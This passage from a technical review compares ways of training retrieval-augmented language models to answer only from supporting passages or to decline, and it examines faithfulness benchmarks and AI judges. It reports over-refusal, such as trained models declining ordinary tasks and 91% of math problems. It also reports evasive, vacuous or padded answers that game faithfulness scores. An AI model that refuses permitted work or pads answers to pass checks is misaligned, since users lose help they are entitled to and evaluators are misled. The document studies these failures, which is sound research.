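Zhang and colleagues paired sufficient and insufficient passages in PFaithBench, a benchmark with 3,344 test cases. In one, the question is when Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient passage includes the year, 1852. The insufficient one omits the state and the year but keeps everything else, including a list of Supreme Court cases on private schooling, so a model can't use topic or style to determine whether to answer.

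Some questions are multi-hop, meaning they need facts from several passages. For these, the team replaced one necessary passage with an irrelevant one. For the others, a language model rewrote the passage without the answer, and two postgraduate students checked the rewrites and rejected more than a fifth of them.

Besides over-answering and over-refusal, PFaithBench measures how often a model handles both versions of a question correctly. Llama-3.1-8B answered 65% of the sufficient versions correctly and declined 51% of the insufficient ones, but it did both for only 33% of the questions, about the rate expected if the two abilities were unrelated.

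Zhang and colleagues report that over-answering was the larger error in 35 of 39 models, though the averages they print give 34. Most models therefore start out answering too often, and training risks making them evasive. The count covers open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters and treats the thinking and non-thinking modes of a model separately.

Some of this over-answering may be reasonable. In one case, an altered passage gave the singer Camila Cabello's native language as Catalan, and Llama-3.3-70B answered "Catalan". When the passage no longer mentioned her language, the model answered "Spanish", on the grounds that she was born in Havana. Zhang and colleagues count this as a leak of internal knowledge. But the "according to" test for faithfulness allows some inference, and a reader might accept this one.

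How often a model declines before training also depends on the prompt. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B passages and told it to cite them or decline. It answered only 1% to 4% of the questions, though far more could be answered from the passages. In PFaithBench, the same model answered nearly half of the questions it should have declined. A developer should therefore test the model with the prompt the product will use, measuring both how often it declines answerable questions and how often it answers questions it should decline, before deciding which error to train against.

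### Training on sufficient and insufficient passages

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on such pairs, using GRPO with these rewards:

| Passages | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Because these rewards are meant to train faithfulness, the model loses a point for answering when the passages lack the answer, even if its answer is true.

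The training data need both kinds of passages, which are easy to get by taking answerable questions from one dataset and unanswerable questions from another. A test of this approach combined multi-hop questions with single-hop ones, which need only one passage each. The table shows the errors of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training data | Multi-hop: over-answering | Multi-hop: over-refusal | Single-hop: over-answering | Single-hop: over-refusal |
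|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Multi-hop sufficient, single-hop insufficient | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Single-hop sufficient, multi-hop insufficient | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both versions of each question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

When every multi-hop question in training had insufficient passages, the model learned to recognise the dataset instead of checking the passages, and it declined 95.6% of the multi-hop questions it could have answered. Training on each question with both sufficient and insufficient passages reduced this to 10.6%, and the model also answered fewer questions it should have declined.

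The shortcut also affected results on ConFiQA, a third dataset that the team had not used in training. On its unaltered passages, the model that had learned to answer single-hop questions over-answered 83.2% of the time. But Qwen3-4B, trained on the same mismatched data, did not learn the shortcut and over-refused only 9.6% of multi-hop questions.

### How many training questions should be answerable?

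The next experiment varied the share of training examples with sufficient passages. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on multi-hop questions. The last column gives the share of questions that the model answered, rightly or wrongly, when the passages were sufficient and declined when they were insufficient.

| Share with sufficient passages | Over-answering | Over-refusal | Both decisions right |
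|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5% | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| 25% | 28.8% | 12.1% | 60.6% |
| 50% | 17.8% | 13.6% | 69.1% |
| 75% | 36.1% | 5.9% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The rewards explain the general pattern. Suppose a model thinks the passages suffice with probability *s*, and that 80% of its answers are right when they do. The expected reward is $0.8s - (1-s)$ for answering and $(1-s) - s$ for declining, so answering has the higher expected reward when *s* is above 0.53. A model that could not tell sufficient passages from insufficient ones would have to rely on the share of sufficient passages in the training data. It would get the most reward by always declining if that share were 25%, and by always answering if it were 75%. A model gains much from reading the passages closely only when the split is nearly even.

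The penalty for wrong answers matters too. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reward of −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer when the passages were sufficient, and report the same overall trend. But when only 25% of the questions in the training mix were answerable, Llama-3.1-8B over-refused 52.3% of the time on the unaltered ConFiQA passages, compared with 11.4% under the original rewards. With an even split, the two figures were almost equal. If a model often answers wrongly early in training, the harsher penalty pushes it more strongly towards refusing, and a mix with few answerable questions gives it few chances to recover. Qwen3-4B was again hardly affected.

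The right mix also depends on what the model has already learned. *To Answer or to Abstain* trained search agents, models that look up their own passages, with 30% of the training questions unanswerable. An agent trained from scratch declined 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% without the unanswerable questions to 30.5% with them. An agent that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples declined only 1.8%.

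### Trust-Align: preference pairs that favour refusals

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, taught refusal with DPO. Their method, Trust-Align, builds its training data in four steps:

1. Collect about 10,000 questions from three datasets and find five documents that together contain as much of each reference answer as possible.
2. Combine the questions with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant documents, giving about 70,000 inputs. For the unanswerable inputs, choose documents that resemble the relevant ones but do not support the answer.
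3. Write the preferred responses. GPT-4 combines the reference claims with citations for answerable inputs. Unanswerable inputs get a stock apology for not finding an answer in the search results.
4. Fine-tune Llama-2-7B on the source datasets, collect its faulty responses to the same inputs, and use the worst half as the rejected responses. This leaves 19,000 pairs.

The method depends on GPT-4 and on reference answers, so only the rejected half of each pair resembles self-supervised data. Using near-miss documents is sensible, because a model could spot unrelated ones without reading closely.

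Llama-3-8B needed refusal examples in its training data to learn when to decline. When the team removed the unanswerable questions from that data, the model answered every question in ASQA, including the 36% that its passages could not answer. With them, it answered 56.4% of the questions, and its Trust-Score rose from 59.0 to 69.2. This score averages three measures: answer correctness, the choice between answering and declining, and citation quality.

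The score for that choice is an average, so it doesn't show the balance between over-answering and over-refusal. The published figures are detailed enough to calculate both errors, and the table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Question set | Questions the passages answer | Over-answering | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64% | 35% | 32% |
| QAMPARI | 30% | 11% | 50% |
| ELI5 | 21% | 10% | 65% |

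So the trained model declined half of the answerable questions in QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, and two thirds of those in ELI5. Some of these refusals may be defensible, because Song and colleagues count a question as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. A model might reasonably decline when the documents support only a third of an explanation, but withholding that third is still evasive by the definition used here.

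The balance of the training data may have contributed to the over-refusal. Of the faulty responses the team chose from, 13,067 answered a question that should have been refused, and 8,786 refused a question that should have been answered. Unless the later selection reversed this imbalance, more pairs trained the model to decline than to answer. The choice of DPO may also matter. On ASQA, ordinary fine-tuning on preferred responses gave an over-refusal rate of about 20%, by the same calculation, compared with 32% for DPO. However, its over-answering rate was higher, at 49% compared with 35%.

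### Refusals outside the training data

Tests by other teams suggest that Trust-Align's refusals spread much further. When Tang and colleagues compared it with their rival method, SSFO, Llama-3-8B's FollowBench score fell from 2.54 to 0.12 after Trust-Align training, and the model apologised instead of analysing a short text. This may be partly because the same stock apology was the right response to thousands of different inputs, so the model could learn to produce it whenever a task looked unfamiliar.

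A second rival team found the same tendency in question answering. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the released 8-billion-parameter Trust-Align model on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. The model declined 97.6% of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 9.7% of the answerable ones, compared with 70.6% for an untrained Llama-3.1-8B. Both teams had an interest in a poor result for Trust-Align, and Zhao and colleagues may have hurt the model's performance by adding three worked examples to its usual prompt. But the two teams found the same kind of failure on different tests, and Trust-Align's own figures also show it.

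Other refusal training can also make a model decline tasks it was not trained to decline. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied R-Tuning to CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and relabelled a question "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled answers was right. On school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the model then declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%. The same model had solved 83.0% with prompting alone.

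Refusal training doesn't always have this effect. Zhang and colleagues' trained models scored close to the untrained models on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. Their rewards penalised unwarranted refusals directly. GRPO also trains a model on its own current answers, so it can correct over-refusal as it appears, which R-Tuning cannot do because it trains a model to imitate fixed labels.

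### Ground-GRPO: first answering, then declining

Sim and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Trust-Align's, switched to reinforcement learning. In the first stage of their method, Ground-GRPO, the model trains on 300 answerable questions and earns rewards for correct statements and citations. In the second, it trains on 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, with an added reward for choosing correctly between answering and declining. This order should help because a model that can already find answers has less to gain from refusing.

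On all three question sets, all three models scored better at choosing whether to answer or decline when trained in both stages than in either stage alone. Training in both stages also gave the highest overall Trust-Score in most cases.

The method did not work for every model. Before training, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B declined far too often, answering almost nothing. Afterwards it answered 100% of the questions, including ones it should have declined. A version of the model trained to reason before answering ended up with a more balanced answer rate, as did the Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode.

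Sim and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model to recognise unanswerable questions. When their Qwen3 models reasoned first, the share of questions they answered fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, and they made better decisions about when to decline. PFaithBench found nearly the opposite. Switching on the thinking mode of Qwen3-8B raised over-answering from 18.4% to 41.2%, and most other Qwen models also over-answered more. PFaithBench prompted every model to write out its reasoning, even in the non-thinking mode, so it compared shorter with longer reasoning. This may explain the difference. A brief check of the passages may help a model detect that something is missing, while a long one may give it time to construct an answer anyway.

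### GRACE: passages from several retrievers

The insufficient passages used in training should resemble what a real search system returns when it fails. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected passages for each question in five ways: matching keywords, comparing meanings, comparing meanings and then re-ranking the results, taking the known evidence, and choosing passages at random.

For each method, a program split the questions at random into two halves. In one half, it made sure the evidence was present, replacing the lowest-ranked passages if necessary. In the other, it replaced the evidence with distracting passages. The number of passages stayed the same, so a model couldn't use it to tell the halves apart. The labels come from the evidence already marked in the datasets, so nobody had to annotate the new examples.

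If the model judges the passages sufficient, it must quote the evidence and answer. Otherwise it must say that it is relying on its own knowledge, and may add a best guess. GRACE counts the second response as declining, even if it includes a guess. A guess with this warning could be more useful than a bare refusal, but training never checks whether the guess is right.

The next table compares the rewards in the three methods that use sufficiency labels, leaving out points for format. GRACE's content score measures how closely the quoted evidence and the answer match the references. Ground-GRPO's figures assume a one-statement answer, with a correct citation if the statement is right.

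| Case | Zhang and colleagues | Ground-GRPO | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient passages, right answer | 1 | 1.5 | 1 + content score |
| Sufficient passages, wrong answer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 + content score |
| Sufficient passages, refusal | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient passages, answer | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient passages, refusal | 1 | up to 1 | 1 |
| Answering pays if passages suffice with probability above | 53% | 43% | 36% |

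The last row assumes that 80% of answers from sufficient passages are right and that GRACE's content score averages 0.8. GRACE favours answering most strongly, because a refusal never earns the content score.

The results below come from tests with three retrieved passages per question. An AI judge decided whether the answers were correct.

| Model | QASPER: answerable, right | QASPER: unanswerable, declined | HotpotQA: answerable, right | HotpotQA: unanswerable, declined |
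|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |

On QASPER, both models declined far more of the unanswerable questions and lost few right answers. On HotpotQA, the prompted Llama model was already evasive. GRACE corrected this, but the resulting model answered more than half of the questions it should have declined.

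The variety of passages in the training data seems to matter. Qwen3-4B declined 66.2% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions after training on the full data, but 59.8% after training on simpler data, in which answerable questions came only with their evidence and unanswerable ones only with distractors. Leaving out the step that adds or removes evidence had no effect or helped slightly when the test used a retriever familiar from training, but lowered overall accuracy from 83.6% to 80.6% when the retriever was unfamiliar. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of two or three points are uncertain.

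Zhao and colleagues also tested ARENA, a method whose reward does not account for missing evidence. Its released 8-billion-parameter model answered 69.2% of the answerable QASPER questions correctly but declined only 0.4% of the unanswerable ones.

### TruthRL and the confidence threshold

If the goal is truth, the reward doesn't need to know whether the passages suffice. Wei and colleagues trained models with GRPO and gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward for answering is

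$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

This is above 0, the reward for declining, when *p* is above one half. At 60% confidence, answering earns 0.2 on average, and at 40% it loses 0.2. With a reward of *d* for declining and a penalty of *w* for a wrong answer, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{d + w}{1 + w}$$

Raising the penalty to 3 would move the threshold to 75%, which might suit questions about drug doses. If wrong answers carry no penalty and declining earns no reward, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

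GRPO applies this threshold through the answers it samples. Suppose a group of four contains one right answer, two wrong ones and a refusal. The mean reward is −0.25, so the refusal gets a positive advantage of 0.30, while the right answer gets 1.51. If two answers were right and one wrong, the refusal's advantage would be −0.30. By this arithmetic, a refusal is penalised only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, whereas Wei and colleagues describe it as penalised whenever the group contains a right answer.

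They also tried two other rewards for declining. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with retrieved passages. The thresholds follow from the formula, and the first row is for the model before training.

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
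| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Refusals rose with the threshold, as the formula predicts. Raising the reward for refusing from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points but also cut right answers by 6.1. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward. However, their main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is exactly what a reward of 0 trains for. If each refusal counted for half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much a user minds a wrong answer compared with a refusal.

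With a reward of 0 for refusals, Llama-3.1-8B did not simply become more cautious. Averaged over four sets of questions with retrieval, its right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4% after training, and its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6%, while its right answers fell slightly, from 38.6% to 37.6%. When refusals received −1, the same as errors, Llama reached 52.2% right, but 47.7% of its answers were wrong and it almost never declined.

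These gains are in truthfulness, and not necessarily in faithfulness to the retrieved passages. The model receives the full reward for a correct answer from memory even if the passages do not contain it, and the tests do not record whether the passages supported the answers.

### AWA-RL: a separate threshold for each question

A fixed reward for declining treats easy and hard questions alike. *To Answer or to Abstain* describes a method, AWA-RL, that sets the reward for declining separately for each question. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds the reward for declining.

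Before this training, a version of the agent that never declines answers each question several times, which gives an estimate *p* of its success rate. The basic reward for declining is then

$$1 - \max(p,\,0.05)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent succeeds 30% of the time. With $\gamma$ at 1, declining earns 0.70 and is clearly the better choice. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, it earns only 0.21, so the agent should try to answer. At that setting, declining pays only for questions with a success rate below about 25%. The low threshold is meant to offset the temptation to skip a long search, since declining takes far less work.

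The reward for declining also changes during training. It falls, and can reach −1, if the agent declines more often than the estimates predict, and it rises if the agent declines too rarely. A fixed reward has no such correction, which helps explain why a reward of just 0.05 led another agent to refuse nearly everything.

The table gives average results on three sets of multi-hop questions. The agent was built on Qwen2.5-7B and was first trained on examples from a stronger model.

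| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

At $\gamma = 0.2$, AWA-RL gave about as many wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.2, but its share of right answers was four percentage points higher. Compared with no reward for declining, its share of wrong answers was nearly 16 points lower and its share of right answers only 2.3 points lower. When the agent trained from scratch, AWA-RL also kept it from collapsing into refusing everything, but $\gamma = 1$ made it too cautious. It declined 36.0% of questions and got only 32.2% right, compared with 49.3% when it earned nothing for declining.

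The estimates need an extra pass through the training questions, and they reflect what the model could do before training. In a related approach, Wei and colleagues gave a full point for declining any question the untrained model had never answered correctly. This slightly lowered their main score, which they attribute to the model's abilities changing during training while the labels stayed the same. AWA-RL's running correction only partly addresses this mismatch, because it adjusts the overall refusal rate but not the estimate for each question.

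Linking refusals to past success also has a social drawback, which *To Answer or to Abstain* acknowledges. Models tend to do worse on questions about minority cultures and under-represented groups, so this training would reward them for declining those questions more often. Users who ask these questions could then get fewer answers, even when a longer search would have found one.

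## How can a test tell a faithful answer from an evasive one?

After training a model to be more faithful or to decline more often, a developer needs a test that measures both how well the passages support the model's answers and how much of the needed information those answers contain.

### Support and coverage

Suppose a user asks, "Where is the museum in Bob Marley's old home, and when did it open?" The two passages from the earlier example support both facts the user needs. The museum is in Kingston, and it opened on 11 May 1986.

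Support precision *P* is the share of the answer's claims that the passages support. Coverage *C* is the share of the needed facts that the answer conveys, counting only facts that the passages contain. The usual way to combine them is the harmonic mean:

$$P = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}, \qquad C = \frac{\text{needed facts conveyed}}{\text{needed facts in the passages}}, \qquad F = \frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

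*F* is low whenever either part is low, and it is zero when the answer conveys none of the needed facts.

| Answer | P | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous: "Bob Marley's old home is now a museum." | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial: "It is in Kingston." | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Full, with an unsupported remark: "It is in Kingston. It opened on 11 May 1986. That was the fifth anniversary of Marley's death." | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
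| Both passages, pasted word for word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Support precision ranks the vacuous answer above the full one, and *F* reverses the order. Neither measure can detect copying.

The harmonic mean weights the two parts equally, which may not suit every use. A common variant, $F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)PC/(\beta^2 P + C)$, gives precision more weight when $\beta$ is below 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the partial answer now scores higher, at 0.83 against 0.71 for the full one. The combined score alone doesn't show how the parts were weighted, so a report should also give *P* and *C*.

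Counting coverage also changes how models compare. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four benchmarks from Google, one of which asks questions about images. Human annotators list the essential facts for each question, and a response counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 58.8%, but Gemini covered the essential facts 67.7% of the time and GPT-5 59.9%. On the combined measure they were about level, at 44.1% for GPT-5 and 46.9% for Gemini, with margins of about 3.5 points.

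A second benchmark in the suite, which tests knowledge without documents, shows why accuracy on attempted questions is a poor measure on its own. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and was right on 49.6% of those it attempted, slightly better than GPT-5.1's 48.7%. But GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% of all the questions correctly, while GPT-5.1 answered 43.2%.

### FACTS Grounding and its eligibility test

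The suite's benchmark for faithfulness to documents is FACTS Grounding. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 1,719 requests, each paired with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. The model must write a long response using only the document.

AI judges first decide whether the response addresses the request well enough to be eligible. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response mentions only "challenges". This response is faithful to the company's financial report but ineligible. The judges then decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support. The whole response counts as inaccurate if it is ineligible or if any of these claims is unsupported.

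The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. The table shows average scores for five of the nine models tested.

| Model | Before disqualification | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% |

Disqualifying responses swapped the top two models but lowered average scores by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. The eligibility judges were poor at finding evasion, so this small fall doesn't show that evasion was rare. Their published error rates on 450 labelled responses imply that each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible ones and wrongly flagged between 5% and 16% of the eligible ones. The benchmark disqualifies a response only if all three judges agree, so together they caught at most 19% of the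 ineligible responses in that test and may have wrongly flagged up to 5% of the eligible ones. The fall in scores could therefore greatly understate evasion, or it could come mostly from false alarms.

The judges also decided eligibility without seeing the document, because their decisions matched the human labels better when the prompt left it out. They therefore couldn't tell whether a refusal was warranted or evasive.

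The current version, FACTS Grounding v2 (December 2025), keeps the same requests but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9%, GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Cheng and colleagues give no scores from before disqualification, so how much disqualification changed these newer models' scores is unknown. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the data-science platform Kaggle holds the private part of each test set, which makes it harder to train a model on the questions.

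The new judges still make many mistakes. On 320 responses with human labels, the published figures imply that GPT-5 rejected 46 of the 68 unfaithful responses but also 69 of the 252 faithful ones, so most of its rejections were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected only 33 of the unfaithful responses and 42 of the faithful ones. Wrong rejections probably give short responses an advantage, since each extra claim is another that the judge could wrongly mark as unfaithful.

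Eligibility is also pass or fail. A response that gives two of a document's five reasons may be eligible, and adding the other three could lower its score but not raise it. The test can remove the emptiest responses, but unlike coverage, it doesn't reward completeness.

### A test that controlled length

If brevity raises faithfulness scores, a developer might try to correct for length statistically. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tried this on 50 questions. GPT-5.1 answered each question three times from the same passages, with instructions that differed only in how long the answer should be. It then scored each answer by the share of its claims that the passages supported. The last column of the table removes the average effect of length, using a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the token count.

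| Instruction | Average tokens | Faithfulness | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| No guidance on length | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| In detail, with supporting facts | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

The detailed answers ranked last before the adjustment and first after it. They scored lower before it because their claims had support less often. Levy and colleagues instead conclude that short answers had scored better only because they contain fewer claims to check. That would explain a difference in verdicts on whole answers, as in FACTS Grounding, but not a difference in the share of claims with support. If every claim were equally likely to have support, the expected share would be the same for two claims as for twelve.

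The adjustment for length is also doubtful. Among the detailed answers, longer ones tended to be less faithful, with a correlation of −0.46. Among the other two groups the correlation was only −0.06, yet the adjustment lowers their scores as if length had the same effect there.

If every 20 tokens contained one claim, a short answer would have about 1.6 supported claims and 0.4 unsupported ones, and a detailed answer would have about 8.0 supported and 4.4 unsupported. Whether the detailed answer is better depends on how many of its supported claims the reader needed, which only coverage measures.

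Fifty questions are enough to detect a large difference between instructions, but not a small one. In another sample of 50 answers from the same paper, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.24. With that spread, the difference between two instructions would have a margin of error of about 0.09. The raw gap of 0.18 between short and detailed answers is well outside that margin, but the gap of 0.04 between the first two instructions is within it. The reversed gap of 0.11 barely exceeds the margin, which doesn't include uncertainty in the adjustment. One model wrote and judged all the answers, so the results might differ with other models.

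A prompt's instructions may affect faithfulness more than the length of the answers does. In a separate comparison, Levy and colleagues replaced a request for one concise sentence with a prompt to cite the supporting passage for each claim. Faithfulness rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in one pipeline, even though the citation prompt produces longer answers.

Comparing only answers of similar length controls for length without fitting a line. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) sorts answers into bins by length and matches hallucinated answers with non-hallucinated ones from the same bin. After matching, a classifier that used only answer length did little better than chance at detecting hallucinations. This method would be less useful if training shortened nearly every answer, because few answers from before and after training would be similar in length.

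### CORE: removing trivial and repeated claims

A long answer can also score high on support by adding obvious facts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that he is human has perfect precision. Their method filters an answer's claims before a checker scores them.

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. A second model compares each claim with a list of statements that are true of almost anything in the domain, such as "this person exists". The weight of a claim *c* is $w(c) = \min_h\,[-\log p(c \mid h)]$, where *h* is a statement on the list and $p(c \mid h)$ is the estimated probability of the claim given that statement.
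3. A program chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight, provided that no claim in the set implies another. It leaves out claims that follow from the list.
4. The checker calculates the share of the chosen claims that have support.

A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3.0. Repeating a claim doesn't help, because the copies imply each other and only one can stay.

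To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. The table shows the share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Biographies | Without CORE | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

CORE ranks the ordinary biographies first again while changing their score only slightly. But the obvious and repeated text was deliberately bad, and a model that learned to pad its answers during training might do so less blatantly. The filter also depends on models that can misjudge whether one claim implies another.

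For retrieved documents, a developer could add the user's question to the list of obvious statements, which would work much like Pham and colleagues' vacuity test. But CORE would still measure only precision, so "It is in Kingston" would get full marks even though it leaves out half of what the user asked for.

### RAGferee: one model to judge several qualities

A reward model scores answers and can serve as either a judge or a training signal. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to judge answers based on retrieved passages. They collected answers to MS MARCO questions from several language models and had DeepSeek-V3 label them. For an answerable question, the preferred answer addresses the question and stays within the passages, while the rejected one fails to do at least one of these. For an unanswerable question, the preferred response declines and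 the rejected one answers. They trained on 4,000 pairs, about a tenth of them for unanswerable questions.

The table compares their largest model with Skywork, a general-purpose reward model of similar size. It shows how often each model scored the better response higher across the 2,000 response pairs in ContextualJudgeBench. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What makes the better response better | Skywork, 27B | RAGferee, 24B |
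|---|---|---|
| It answers an answerable question | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| It declines an unanswerable question | 23.2% | 81.6% |
| Faithfulness, question answering | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| Completeness, question answering | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| Completeness, summaries | 69.7% | 65.3% |
| Conciseness, question answering | 43.5% | 76.5% |

Training made the model much better at recognising warranted refusals without making it favour unwarranted ones. It hardly improved the model's judgement of completeness, probably because the pairing rules never rank a full answer above a partial one when both address the question and stay within the passages. A model that recognises concise answers much better than complete ones could encourage brevity if used as a training reward.

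Some of the refusals it learned from may also have been unwarranted. Coman and colleagues relabelled a question as unanswerable if any passage that contributed to its answer was missing from a newer document collection, even if the remaining passages still contained the answer.

### Errors in the instruments

Many AI judges favour wordy answers. In the conciseness pairs of ContextualJudgeBench, the worse response includes more than the user asked for, sometimes text copied from the source. OpenAI's o1 chose the concise answer to a question in both orders of presentation only 15.3% of the time, while random guessing would do so 25% of the time. A judge with this preference could reward padding and copying, and could mistake a useful short answer for an evasive one.

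Judges can also disagree about which system is better while agreeing fairly well on single answers. In the study by Levy and colleagues, two human annotators scored 50 answers, and their scores correlated at 0.83 and 0.77 with GPT-5.1's. But when AI annotators compared answers from 12 pipelines in pairs, the resulting ranking correlated at −0.36 with the ranking by faithfulness score. With only 12 pipelines, the negative correlation could be chance, but it is a reason not to trust small differences between systems.

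Using the same checker for training and testing, as REFO avoided doing, hides any errors the checker misses. Suppose 20 of every 100 sentences are unsupported and the checker misses four of them, so it reports an error rate of 16%. If training removes the 16 it catches, the reported rate falls to zero, but four of the remaining 84 sentences, or 4.8%, are still unsupported. Further training could make these errors more common while the reported rate stayed at zero. A separate checker helps with this problem but not with vacuous answers, since Pham and colleagues' held-out checker also accepted "A film was made."

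One weakness of coverage is that it depends on a list of needed facts. As with RHIO's claim recall, a list taken from one person's answer can omit useful facts or include ones that the retrieved passages lack. It is safer to have two people build the list from the question and the passages. Matching answers to the list also introduces errors. In the image benchmark, automatic coverage scores had a correlation of only 0.64 with human ones.

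### The smallest useful set of measurements

Four measurements would expose the main forms of evasion.

| Measurement | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| Support for the sentences that are neither copied nor vacuous, using a checker that training did not use | Unsupported claims hidden among safe sentences |
| Coverage of the needed facts on answerable questions | Omitted facts, vacuous answers and irrelevant padding |
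| Share of copied words | Pasting from the passages |
| Refusal rates on the same questions with sufficient and with insufficient passages | Over-refusal and over-answering |

None of the four measurements can replace the others. An answer that just copies a passage can have full coverage, and a model that declines only when it should can still leave out half of each answer. Coverage falls when a model wrongly declines, but it can't detect over-answering, because when a model should decline, the passages contain no needed facts to count. The last measurement corresponds to PFaithBench's two error rates.

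A developer should take all four measurements before and after training, using the same questions and the same prompt. Using more questions makes the measurements more precise. A refusal rate of 10% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points with 50 questions and about two points with 1,000.
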